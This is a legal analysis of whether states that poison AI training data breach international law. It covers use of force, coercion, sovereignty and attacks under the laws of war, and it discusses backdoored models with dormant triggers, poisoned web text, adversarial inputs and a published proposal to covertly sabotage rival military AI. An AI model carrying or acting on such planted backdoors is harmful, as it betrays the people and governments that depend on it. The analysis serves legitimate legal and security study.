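International lawyers decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force mainly by its scale and effects. Australia, for example, asks whether the scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as force, according to *Use of force* in the Cyber Law Toolkit, a CCDCOE legal reference. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, gives clear examples, such as causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam to cause a flood, or crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control.

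Most operations are harder to classify. Schmitt recalls in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium* that in 1999 he proposed a list of factors to consider, including how severe, immediate and measurable the harm is, how directly the operation causes it, and how far the operation intrudes into the target's systems. He argued that force need not involve physical damage or injury, partly because the International Court of Justice had counted arming and training guerrillas as force.

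In *This Means War! (Maybe?)*, Poché, a US Army officer, applies factors like these to two real cases. Poché calls the cyber attacks on Estonia a "cyberwar that wasn't", but the operation against Iran a likely act of cyberwar.

The best-known operation against Iran is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant and is widely thought to be the work of the United States and Israel. Corn and Jensen note that many people consider it a use of force, but that no state has said so. They also cite the Soviet pipeline disaster, part of the Farewell Dossier episode. These cases show that states sabotage each other in peacetime, but not that such sabotage is lawful. They are also poor precedents for sabotage that falls short of a use of force, because an operation that wrecks a pipeline has much the same effect as bombing it.

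Poisoned web text looks much less like force by Schmitt's factors. Any harm is delayed and depends on what developers do. A state that publishes on its own website does not intrude into anyone's systems, and the effect of one planted article on a model is very hard to measure. A slanted answer about history also does not directly injure anyone.

Severe harm could change this assessment. Conti, who wants the United States to poison Chinese and Russian military AI, concedes that a campaign could in theory cause a misfire and physical destruction. If a poisoned targeting system killed people, it would be much harder to argue that the poisoning was not a use of force, though lawyers could still dispute whether a fault planted years earlier caused the deaths directly enough.

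The United States has a particular reason not to classify poisoning as force. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self defence*, it has consistently argued, unlike most commentators, that any illegal use of force permits self-defence, not just a grave one. If it classified poisoning as force, then by its own reasoning the victims of American data poisoning could respond with force.

### What coercion requires

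The International Court of Justice has called coercion "the very essence" of unlawful intervention without defining it, as Helal points out in *On Coercion in International Law* (2019). In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the court held that the United States had intervened by funding rebels in Nicaragua, even though the funding alone was not a use of force. It also held that the United States had not breached the rule against intervention by suspending aid, cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota and imposing a trade embargo, but it gave no reasons.

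Corn and Jensen argue that whether corrupting data is coercive depends mainly on what the saboteur intended, and that the corruption alone does not show coercion. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions or to deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation might be coercive. Whether the data is public or private has little bearing on coercion, though it may affect whether the operation concerns a matter reserved to the state. They recommend judging each case separately and note that there is little, if any, state practice to go on.

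On a narrow reading, such as the Dutch government's, coercion means compelling a state to take a course of action that it would not otherwise voluntarily pursue. The typical case is a demand backed by a threat. Secret poisoning involves no demand, and the victim may never know it happened. Wheatley notes that lawyers often think of coercion as making the victim act consciously but unwillingly, an idea that is hard to apply to hidden operations.

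Some governments read "coercion" more widely and include actions that deprive a state of control over a decision. New Zealand refers to an intention to deprive the target state of control over its inherently sovereign functions. Australia's examples include manipulating an electoral system to change the result and interfering with the stability of another country's financial system. The wider reading explains why so many governments regard tampering with a vote count as intervention, even though it involves no threat and works best if the victim never discovers it.

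### Corrupting a rival's AI programme

If a state poisons data to slow the improvement of a rival's models, this is probably not coercion on the narrow reading, because the rival's government can keep its AI policy but gets worse results from it.

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to hold back China's chip industry, much as a state might poison training data to slow a rival's AI. China says these export controls violate trade rules, and it is unclear whether they could also count as intervention. If they do not, poisoning cannot be an intervention merely because it aims to slow a rival's technology. Its method might still make it one, since poisoning damages something the rival is building for itself, while export controls withhold a country's own products.

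Under the wider reading, the answer depends on what the operation damages and how badly. China's government has announced a strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a state is normally free to decide such a policy for itself. A private company's chatbot has a weaker claim to protection. Corn writes in the 2020 essay *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* that even a government's purely commercial activities generally fall outside the rule.

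Minor damage would probably not be coercive either. If a developer notices a fault and retrains its model, it loses time and money, but its government still controls the country's AI policy. Corn and Jensen accept that sabotage could sometimes be coercive, depending on where the data comes from and how valuable it is at that stage of AI development.

On this reading, Conti's plan may be harder to defend than sabotage of a commercial developer. National defence is a central function of the state, and a hidden fault in an army's drones could reduce the government's control over defence. Targeting the military would limit the harm to civilians, but the rule against intervention is more likely to protect a military target than a commercial one.

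### Deceiving a rival's voters

Poisoning meant to influence voters raises a different problem, because states have long used propaganda abroad and have generally rejected proposals to ban it. On the narrow reading, a voter who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot can still look elsewhere and vote as they please. Even Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, which included hacking and posing as Americans, may have lacked the element of coercion, according to *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*.

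Corn argues for a wider reading in which deception can take the place of force. He draws on domestic criminal law, mostly American. A thief who tricks an owner into handing over property commits larceny, because consent obtained by fraud is not genuine. American human trafficking law likewise covers recruiting victims by fraud as well as by force. On this view, a state that secretly deceives voters undermines their free choice much as it would by threatening them.

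Corn would not prohibit open propaganda, since the target state can identify the source and respond. But he would presume that covert deception aimed at voters or the election process is unlawful intervention. He would judge an operation by its potential effect, so even a failed attempt could violate the rule against intervention.

Nicholas Tsagourias, quoted by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, similarly argues that disinformation replaces a people's authentic process of self-determination with an artificial one. *International law and the challenge of disinformation* (Smulders, 2026) reports that in 2024 Austria gave an example of what it considers prohibited intervention, in which a foreign state spreads disinformation about corruption in a government and the government eventually resigns.

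Objections to this kind of propaganda are also much older than the internet. Smulders points to a 1981 UN General Assembly declaration that condemned hostile propaganda, though such declarations are not binding in themselves. Smulders favours a broader interpretation of the law, but finds the prevailing view still conservative about operations that work by changing people's minds.

A poisoned chatbot fits Corn's account of covert deception better than an openly Russian news site does, because a model can repeat what it has learned with no sign of the source. If poisoning made a chatbot give voters the wrong election date, it would probably count as intervention under Corn's test. A slight bias in a chatbot's account of a border dispute would much less clearly qualify. The bias would have to be capable of substantially impairing a state's control over its own affairs, and experiments on how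 models answer questions do not show that it is.

The poisoner's intention matters too, since Germany and New Zealand both say that coercion must be intentional. Chinese state media has probably affected chatbots' answers about China, but there is no evidence that China published it for that purpose. By this standard, publishing it does not count as intervention just because it affected the models.

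Corn's wider reading of coercion, which can include deception, is hard to reconcile with the argument he makes with Jensen. He proposed it as a way to restrain countries such as Russia and China, but a developer that trains on secretly poisoned data has also been deceived. On this reading, corrupting the data behind a Chinese government programme is closer to intervention than he and Jensen suggest. Both positions can be right if the sabotage avoids matters reserved to the Chinese state, but it is hard to undermine a national AI strategy without affecting such matters.

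### Copying data and altering it

Corn and Jensen's comparison of poisoning with espionage is limited to the claim that no rule bans either activity as such. A spy who copies a dataset leaves it unchanged, whereas a poisoner changes or adds to the data so that people will rely on a model that has learned the wrong thing.

Some writers on espionage law similarly distinguish between copying data without permission and manipulating or destroying it. *The Sound of Silence*, a paper on why governments say so little about the law in this area, treats cyber attacks, cyber espionage and information operations as distinct threats. Poisoning resembles a cyber attack when the aim is to break a rival's model and an information operation when the aim is to spread propaganda, and the poisoner collects no secrets in either case.

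Lawyers also disagree about whether peacetime espionage itself is lawful, as Terry (2020) describes in *The Riddle of the Sands*. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes the middle position that cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but the method used may. A minority of the manual's experts thought that espionage creates an exception for some otherwise illegal operations. That exception would be of little use to a poisoner who is not gathering information.

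Industrial espionage is a closer comparison for an operation meant to slow a rival's AI companies, and governments have been less willing to accept it than other espionage. In 2015 the G20 countries declared that no country should conduct or support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The United States and China made a similar commitment to each other that year. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the prevailing view is that international law still does not ban such theft. The G20 declaration's language on theft also does not cover corrupting a competitor's data.

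Governments tolerate espionage partly because so many of them practise it. Corn and Jensen's examples of sabotage are weaker evidence of acceptance, because governments seldom admit to such operations or defend them as lawful. No state has called Stuxnet a use of force, which could mean that governments thought it was legal or that they wanted to keep their own options open.

### Permission under American law

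Conti bases his case for covert poisoning mainly on American law. Title 50 of the US Code defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the American government's role. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition. Covert action requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. An intelligence agency could lead the operation with support from the Department of Defense, as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

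Conti would also apply some principles from the laws of war, such as targeting only military systems. He accepts that these principles would not be legally binding in peacetime, but thinks they would help protect America's reputation. If a corrupted system harmed civilians, for example, the rival might blame the United States.

However, approval under Title 50 does not make an operation lawful under international law, because a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. The statute determines who in the US government may authorise the operation and whom they must inform. Conti does not discuss the UN Charter's ban on the use of force or the rule against intervention.

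Covert action often conflicts with that rule. Michael Poznansky, a professor at the US Naval War College, discussed the "hypocrisy costs" of frequent violations in an interview for the Cato Institute. If China authorised the poisoning of American military systems under its own law, the United States would probably not accept that this made the operation lawful.

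## The view that poisoning breaches sovereignty

A state that breaks into a foreign developer's systems and alters its training data may break international law even if it uses no force and coerces nobody. Some governments would call the break-in itself a violation of the other state's sovereignty. Others would first ask what harm it did, and Britain would say there is no separate rule of sovereignty to violate. This disagreement predates concerns about training data. A hidden fault in a model is an unusually hard case for governments that ask about harm, because it may have no visible effect for years.

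### Three positions on breaking in

France, Iran and the African Union (AU) take the view that unauthorised access alone can breach sovereignty. According to CCDCOE, the French armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may constitute "at the least, a breach of sovereignty". CCDCOE also quotes a similar Iranian declaration from 2020, which likewise uses "may". The AU, which has 55 members, was more definite in January 2024. It called any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory unlawful, however little harm results, according to the text reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*.

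The AU argues that a harm threshold would mainly benefit the most powerful states, because states' technical abilities are so unequal. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) notes that nearly all AU members are far more likely to be targets of cyber operations than to launch them. It says the access rule's most important consequence is a ban on cyber espionage abroad. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) likewise argues that after the AU's statement, it is very hard to maintain that such spying is lawful if it does no harm.

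Most Western governments that treat sovereignty as a rule of international law also require a cyber operation to have some effect before it counts as a violation. They generally follow the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, whose tests Lahmann (2021) describes in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*. Under these tests, an operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or a substantial loss of function, or if it interferes with or takes over an inherently governmental function, such as counting votes. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed this approach.

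Lahmann notes that the manual gave little evidence that states had accepted sovereignty as a rule. Some of its drafters later pointed to judgments of the International Court of Justice, and to the UN Security Council's response after Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Argentina in 1960. Lahmann prefers to treat sovereignty as a principle that produces several narrower rules. On that view, the law can still protect a state against operations that involve neither force nor coercion.

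In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, rejected the view that sovereignty is a separate rule, and Britain maintained that position in 2021 and 2022. The United States has been less clear. In 2020 the Pentagon's top lawyer, Paul Ney, said there was not enough consistent state practice to show that international law generally bans remote operations on computers abroad, and noted similarities with the British view. A 2021 American statement accepted that an operation involving neither force nor intervention could be unlawful "in certain circumstances". It added that remote operations are not automatically unlawful, and that this is clearest when they have little or no effect. Opinio Juris counts the United States among the countries that require harm for a breach of sovereignty. Others think it has avoided saying whether sovereignty is a separate rule.

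### Why AI might change the calculation

One of them is Masahiro Kurosaki, a law professor at Tohoku University who chairs a study group on international law for Japan's defence ministry. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), he argues that each government weighs protecting its own networks against being free to operate in other people's. Countries with strong intelligence services have preferred the freedom to operate. With AI, they now also have training data, computing centres and model weights (a model's learned parameters) to protect.

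Kurosaki finds evidence of this change in policy documents. Britain's AI plan describes computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". The Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, citing national security, though the government withdrew the rule in May 2025. By January 2026 more than 50 countries had begun nearly 130 initiatives to build AI that foreigners do not control.

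The legal views that let a government enter foreign networks also make it harder for that government to object when somebody enters its own. In April 2023, for example, Britain hosted a trial in which British, American and Australian drones worked together and the armed forces retrained the drones' AI models in flight. If an adversary had slipped poisoned data into the shared system, Britain could not have called this a violation of its sovereignty without abandoning its own legal position. It would have had to show coercion, and Kurosaki thinks secretly manipulating training data is not coercive because it leaves a government free to choose its policies.

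The policies Kurosaki cites show that governments value AI, but not that they worry enough about poisoning to change their view of the law. The export controls, for instance, concerned the spread of model weights. A thief who copies weights leaves the original working normally, so the effects tests protect poorly against theft too. Kurosaki also accepts that harmless-looking intrusions are an old problem. The hacking group Volt Typhoon had already established itself inside critical American infrastructure without causing immediate damage.

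### Damage that has not happened yet

Suppose that, in peacetime, a state breaks into a developer's storage and adds a few hundred documents that will give the finished model a backdoor. The disks and processors still work, and the developer can still train on the data, so the operation has caused no physical damage. It may cause considerable damage later if the model runs machinery and someone triggers the backdoor, but a lawyer who has to classify the operation now has no damage to cite.

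Malicious software that someone has installed but not yet used raises a similar problem. Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* says the *Tallinn Manual*'s drafters could not agree on whether installing it violates sovereignty if it has no other effect. Costa Rica takes a stricter view and describes malicious software inside a system as "a latent threat to its integrity". Poisoned text is not software and does nothing until a developer trains on it, so it is a weaker case for a violation than installed malicious software.

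### What it means for a model to lose function

The second effects test is more promising for the victim, because a model can stop working properly without damage to the computers that run it. Whether a backdoored model has lost function depends on what its function is.

If a model's function is to answer users' questions, poisoning removes almost none of it, since a poisoned model can do about as well as a clean one on standard tests. On this reading, the model loses function only when the cue that triggers the poisoned behavior appears, and if the cue never appears, there is no violation of sovereignty.

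A defender of the effects tests can reply that a model's function includes obeying the people who are supposed to control it. A backdoor gives someone else control, so the model would be impaired from the moment it learned the backdoor, even if nobody had used it yet. Kurosaki concedes that this argument is available, and dates the possible impairment even earlier, to the moment of poisoning. But he answers that nobody can demonstrate the impairment until it shows itself, perhaps months or years later.

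That answer concerns proof more than law. A fault can exist before anyone finds it, and a developer may find it before the poisoner uses it. The developer might learn from records of the break-in which files had changed. It could then study the added text and perhaps work out the cue, or train a small clean model for comparison. Kurosaki is right, however, that a developer with no such records would struggle to show that anything was wrong with the model, because it wouldn't know the cue.

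The aim of the poisoning also matters. If the aim is to make the model worse at everything, the developer could measure the drop in performance as soon as training ended, though the drop might be too small to count as substantial. Poisoning that slants a chatbot's account of a border dispute is harder to fit into the test, because the chatbot works as well as before and the two governments in the dispute would disagree about which answer was wrong.

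Austria's position provides another way to find an effect before the hidden fault does any harm. CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)* gives an example in which spies enter a foreign ministry's computers. When the ministry discovers them, it has to shut down the whole system and set up a temporary replacement while it cleans the original. Austria considers this a violation of sovereignty, even though the spies only wanted to read the ministry's communications.

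A developer that discovers poison may face a similar interruption, because it may have to withdraw the model and spend weeks retraining it. If that repair is necessary and predictable, it is reasonable to count it as an effect of the intrusion, even though the developer is the one that switches the model off. One objection is that the same intrusion could then be unlawful against a careful victim that finds the poison and lawful against a careless one that does not. Austria's example also involves a ministry, so it does not show that Austria would say the same about a company's chatbot. And the victim has no claim on this basis until it discovers the poison.

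### Models that do a government's work

Interference with a governmental function can violate sovereignty even if it causes no damage. This test supports the view most strongly when the government itself uses the poisoned model, for example to process taxes or plan a military operation. A private company's chatbot generally performs no governmental function, however many citizens use it.

Effects tests are hard to apply to a backdoored model even when a ministry uses it. While the backdoor is dormant, officials make the same decisions they would have made with a clean model, so it is hard to say what the poisoner has interfered with. Once the backdoor does affect a decision, the government has to connect that decision to an intrusion that may have happened years earlier. Many people will have acted in between, including the developer who trained the model and the officials who bought it.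 Kurosaki therefore thinks that effects tests protect a state mainly after the harm has appeared.

The access rule avoids these difficulties, because the violation is complete when the intruder gets in. The victim has to prove the break-in but not what the model learned. Kurosaki does not urge any particular government to adopt the rule, but thinks it may be the only one that fits how poisoning works.

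Kurosaki's view of sovereignty would protect less than his argument suggests. He cites Carlini and colleagues' work on lapsed web addresses to show that poisoning is practical, but buying a lapsed address involves no unauthorised access.

It can also be unclear whose sovereignty the intruder violates. If a state breaks into a dataset stored in one country and a developer in another country trains on it, the intruder has entered only the first country's systems. The AU accepts that an operation against computers in one state may also violate a third state's sovereignty if it causes effects there, such as a loss or impairment of function. So even under the AU's position, the country that ends up with the poisoned model may have to show an effect, and it faces the same questions about what a dormant backdoor has impaired.

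### Whether enough states agree

The 55 members of the AU make up more than a quarter of the world's states, but a rule becomes customary international law only if states follow it consistently and there is evidence that they do so because they believe the law requires it. The conduct of the states most affected counts for more. Kurosaki acknowledges this but still thinks support for the access rule is now broad enough to make it the emerging customary rule.

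States' published positions give reasons to doubt this view. A survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, found that most allies would not regard an operation with negligible effects as a breach of sovereignty. The survey covers positions up to early 2026, when 17 of the 32 NATO members had issued their own and ten more were covered only by a joint European Union declaration. New Zealand reissued its position in June 2025, more than a year after the AU published its own, and still rejects the idea that every unauthorised intrusion violates sovereignty.

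States' conduct matters as well as their published positions. Ney argued in 2020 that governments had stayed silent about countless publicly known intrusions, so one could not conclude that they all considered such intrusions unlawful. An American case supports him. In 2015 intruders stole background-check records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and American officials suspected China. A former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) called the theft "honorable espionage work".

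Kurosaki takes a partial answer from the *Nicaragua* judgment. Breaking a rule does not weaken it if the offender denies the act, because the denial suggests that the act would have been wrong. China has denied stealing the personnel records, and Russia has denied the SolarWinds intrusion, which Britain and the United States attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. But this argument can only preserve a rule that already exists, and it does not fit the United States, which has openly argued that international law permits some intrusions of this kind.

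### What intelligence services would lose

The access rule would outlaw much of the foreign work of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the American NSA, including intrusions that break nothing. Japan has a similar interest. It accepts sovereignty as a rule but has authorised its agencies to enter and disable computers used in cyber attacks. Kurosaki says Japan relies on the harm threshold to do so.

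These governments would give up something they use all the time in exchange for protection of uncertain value. A state prepared to poison a rival's training data in secret is unlikely to stop because more governments call it unlawful. The rule would mainly help afterwards, by giving the victim and its allies a shared legal basis for a response. Even that benefit is uncertain, since the AU expressly reserved its position on whether countermeasures are lawful.

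Kurosaki thinks the United States can reject the access rule without much harm to itself while its cyber capabilities are stronger than everyone else's, but that if China's caught up, it might have more to lose from intrusions than to gain from them. He claims that American policy already implies that poisoning AI systems is wrongful, but that the government avoids saying why in its legal statements. He does not go as far as saying that the United States should adopt the rule now.

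### What recent positions say about AI and data

The position papers that Thailand, New Zealand and Slovenia have published since mid-2025 do not mention AI, though one might expect governments' newest statements to mention training data if Kurosaki is right about where the law is going.

In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and may choose their own path in developing AI. It also opposes sabotage of critical infrastructure and calls for the protection of every country's data. But the paper does not mention poisoning or explain when an intrusion violates sovereignty.

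Austria's 2024 position comes closer to the problem because it addresses companies and data, though its passages on sovereignty do not discuss AI. It says that industrial cyber espionage against corporations "may also" violate sovereignty. Just Security asks why any other unauthorised access should be different if breaking into a chip manufacturer is a violation. Kurosaki asks the same about AI training systems. The question is fair, but Austria has not answered it, and its general test still refers to territorial integrity and governmental functions. Austria also says that destroying government data stored abroad in a "data embassy" may violate the sovereignty of both the state that owns the data and the state that hosts it. This suggests that harming data can violate sovereignty even if no machine is harmed, at least when the data belongs to a government.

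Slovenia said in 2026 that unauthorised intrusions affecting data essential to governmental functions may violate sovereignty. That could cover a break-in that corrupts the training data for a government's own model, perhaps even before anyone has trained on it. But Slovenia generally requires intent to cause the harm, and this part of its position would not protect a commercial developer whose model the government does not use.

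New Zealand's test is less helpful to a victim of poisoning. *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025), issued by the country's foreign ministry, requires significant harmful effects "manifesting on the territory of another state", and a dormant backdoor has not yet had any. The operation's purpose and the nature of its target also count, which would weigh against a state that had sabotaged a military model, but only once there were effects to assess.

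Thailand's wording fits a hidden fault better, though it was apparently not written with AI in mind. Under *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), an operation violates sovereignty if it causes harmful effects on another state's systems or "is reasonably expected to cause" them. The victim could therefore claim a violation before the backdoor worked. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* describes South Korea's view of sovereignty as close to Thailand's.

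This test could suit governments that want to protect their training systems and keep spying. A spy who copies a file does not usually expect to harm the computer that holds it, whereas someone who plants a backdoor intends the model to go wrong. Thailand's wording would do little against the theft of model weights, which worries Kurosaki as much as poisoning does. The victim would also have to show what the poisoner could reasonably have expected, which is hard while the effect of poison on leading models is unknown.

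## Attack under the laws of war, and the gap before a war begins

During an armed conflict, a state that poisons an enemy's data has many more duties if the operation counts as an attack. That depends largely on whether the state could foresee that the poisoning would lead to violence. On the usual view, these duties do not bind a state that poisons data in peacetime, even if the poisoning causes deaths after a war begins.

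### Violence through someone else's weapon

An attack requires violence, but lawyers now look at an operation's effects as well as its means. Adding documents to a dataset could therefore count as an attack, even though the act itself is not violent. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, an analysis of missiles that change course under hostile control, reports wide agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Several states, including Denmark, Norway and the United States, also count foreseeable indirect effects, such as the death of intensive-care patients after a cyber operation cuts off a hospital's electricity.

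This test excludes most propaganda. According to *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* (Bobenrieth and Watts, 2024), the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual treats propaganda as a cyber operation below the level of attack.

A strike caused by poisoned training data is harder to classify, because one side corrupted the data and the other fired the weapon. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) writes that the poisoning could be a lawful ruse, like giving the enemy false information, in which case the army using the weapon is the attacker, or the poisoner could be attacking through the enemy's weapon. Kwik worries that if the law is unclear, each side will call the other the attacker and neither will take the precautions that protect civilians.

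### The Oslo Manual's distinctions

Kwik builds on the Oslo Manual, a non-binding restatement of parts of the laws of war by a group of experts. Its chapter *Remote and Autonomous Weapons* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020) covers hackers who interfere with enemy weapons. A person who takes control of such a weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the extent and for as long as they control it.

Poisoning seldom gives anyone complete control of a weapon. Under the manual, a hacker's responsibility for partial control depends on what they knew and intended. Hackers are responsible for the consequences if they knowingly direct the weapon at a target or type of target they choose, or if they intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they could foresee indiscriminate strikes but didn't intend them, then under the manual they have probably breached more general duties, such as taking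 constant care to spare civilians. Kwik infers that the weapon's user is still the attacker in that case. If a weapon crashes while two sides are fighting for control of it, it may be impossible, according to the manual, to hold either side responsible.

William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, draws a similar line in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), published in the Lieber Institute's *Articles of War*. He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes over an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm. If the state deflects the missile without choosing a new target, it is probably not the attacker. He expects many cases between these two to be difficult.

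Kwik would hold more poisoners responsible than the manual does. Kwik thinks a poisoner who can foresee that a system will strike indiscriminately should have an attacker's duties, even if the poisoner doesn't intend that result. The system's user often cannot detect the fault until it causes harm, leaving only the poisoner able to protect civilians.

### What the poisoner wants and knows

The framework in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* covers both poisoning and inputs designed to fool a finished AI system. It sorts operations by what the party carrying them out wants the system to do.

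| Aim | Kwik's term | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system fire on its own side | Military false positive | Yes |
| Make it fire on civilians | Civilian false positive | Yes |
| Make it waste fire on anything except the poisoner's forces | Agnostic false positive | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it overlook the poisoner's forces | False negative | Usually not |
| Make it less accurate in any way | Random drop | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

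Kwik's historical example of an agnostic false positive comes from the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. Britain presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to destroy homes. Under the framework, indifference to who gets hit does not excuse a state that can foresee that somebody will be hit.

Conti proposes a fault that would stop Chinese and Russian drones recognising American vehicles. This false negative would make the drones less violent, so it is hard to call it an attack. However, some lawyers would count serious damage to an enemy's military capacity as an attack.

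A false negative could amount to perfidy if the system overlooks soldiers because it classifies them as Red Cross staff. The laws of war forbid perfidy, which includes feigning protected status to betray an enemy's trust. Kwik doubts that anyone can betray a machine's trust, but thinks the argument is stronger if a human operator calls off a strike because of the false label.

### The turtles at the market

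*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Kwik, Articles of War, 2024) describes an imaginary case in which a state called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns. The guns kill dozens of villagers on their way home from the market, all of them carrying toy turtles that a vendor had given away. Alpha's enemy, Beta, had made the turtles with a pattern that caused the guns' software to classify them as rifles. Before the article was published, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had made a turtle that fooled a Google image classifier in this way.

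Alpha's guns fired the shots, but Beta wanted them to kill civilians. Beta is therefore the attacker, and handing out the turtles was the attack. Beta has broken the ban on attacking civilians, and the people responsible may have committed a war crime. Alpha still has duties, such as monitoring its guns and intervening when they endanger civilians.

The turtles fooled a system already in use, but poisoning happens earlier, which makes the harm harder to foresee. In another of Kwik's examples, a state poisons an enemy weapon system so that it opens fire too readily, but the enemy does not plan to use it until the following month. The harm depends on where and under what conditions the enemy uses the system. Kwik thinks this is too uncertain to be foreseeable, so responsibility stays with the system's user, who should have checked whether it was reliable. The poisoner may have breached the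 duty of constant care, but did not have to weigh possible civilian deaths against the military advantage.

The usual delay for web text is much longer than a month, and a state that publishes such text does not know who will train on it. Under Kwik's test, poisoning public text would therefore seldom be an attack, even if it later contributed to civilian deaths.

Backdoors are the main exception. Kwik considers them the most likely to qualify as an attack, because the poisoner controls when the fault appears and can foresee much of the effect. That control is also evidence of intent, which investigators would otherwise struggle to prove.

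Where the violence happens may also matter. CCDCOE concludes that a state does not carry out an attack if it redirects an enemy missile into territory the state itself controls, because an attack must be against the adversary. This problem does not arise in the turtle case because Alpha controls the town. If the guns had fired into a town that Beta still held, Beta could have argued that it was not the attacker, even though it intended civilians to die.

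### When a model only gives advice

Planted text is more likely to affect a language model that advises officers than the image-recognising weapons in most of Kwik's examples. Kwik notes that someone could poison such a model to give biased advice, but that the officer would still make the decision. That raises two questions that Kwik leaves open: whether it was reasonable for the officer to follow the advice, and whether the poisoner could foresee that the officer would.

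The answers probably depend on how armed forces use these models. If officers check each recommendation against other intelligence, a poisoner has little reason to expect one false answer to cause a strike. But *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), Klaudia Klonowska's account of an expert workshop in Articles of War, notes that in fast operations it may sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI system's output without checking it further. The more routinely officers do this, the easier it is to foresee that bad advice will lead to violence.

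### Whether data is an object

The laws of war also forbid attacks on civilian objects. If data counts as an object, this rule could protect a civilian dataset even when nobody expects physical harm.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts thought data is not an object, because it is intangible, while a minority thought some data could be. Both groups agreed that an operation against data is an attack if it foreseeably causes physical destruction.

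Governments also disagree about whether data are objects. Schmitt (2024) quotes an Israeli official who limits objects to tangible things, and a Danish statement that data are generally not objects. Costa Rica considers civilian data to be civilian objects. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* reports that Austria agrees, and that France protects content data under the principle of distinction. Biggio and Kastelic describe an expansive view that protects only essential civilian data.

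Under the Israeli and Danish view, a state at war could corrupt a civilian company's training data without attacking an object, provided it could not foresee physical harm. Costa Rica's view would prohibit this unless the data had become a military objective. They could become one if the enemy's armed forces used them, and Germany accepts that even stores of data can become military objectives. The state would then still have to consider whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, because many civilian models may depend on the same dataset.

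The essential-data test would probably protect medical records but not a general collection of web pages. A dataset used to train hospital software would be a closer case. Klonowska calls the test impractical, partly because it is hard to tell when data stop being essential and lose their protection. Klonowska also describes a distinction between process data, such as AI models, and content data, such as the material used to train them. A rule covering only process data would protect a finished model but not its training data, while France's position would cover the training data.

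Even if a dataset is an object, poisoning it may not be an attack. A poisoner often adds documents and leaves the existing ones intact, so the victim would have to argue that the dataset as a whole is damaged because it can no longer be used to train a reliable model.

The International Committee of the Red Cross counts an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, even without physical damage. CCDCOE lists France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among the states that also count loss of function as enough, while Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage. France includes temporary and reversible losses. Under these wider definitions, poisoning that made a model useless could be an attack whether or not data is an object. The definitions would help the victim less against a slight bias or a dormant backdoor, which leaves the model working.

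Armed forces have a reason to resist broad protection for data. If all civilian data counted as objects, some psychological operations against civilians, which many armed forces regard as permissible, could become unlawful. One of Schmitt's examples is replacing material in an enemy's national news broadcast with a deepfake to weaken support for its leader. A state that wanted to poison chatbots with wartime propaganda would have the same reason to resist.

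### Gaps in American doctrine

In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore writes that Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, concluded that data poisoning falls within a legal gap. Bobenrieth's 2024 article with Sean Watts is about how little guidance American military lawyers have on cyber operations that are not attacks. Many kinds of data poisoning would fall into that category, but the article does not mention data poisoning.

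Only 15 of the Law of War Manual's more than 1,200 pages deal with cyber operations, and their substance has not changed since 2015. They offer no specific test for when a cyber operation becomes an attack, but they give examples of operations that may fall short of one, including planting malicious code for later use. An American lawyer might classify a planted backdoor the same way, at least until somebody used it. The manual allows operations below the level of attack to affect civilians directly if there is a military need.

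Bobenrieth and Watts point to two other rules that might restrain such operations. One forbids destroying or seizing enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. American doctrine does not explain whether manipulating data counts as destruction, or what "property" means for intangible things.

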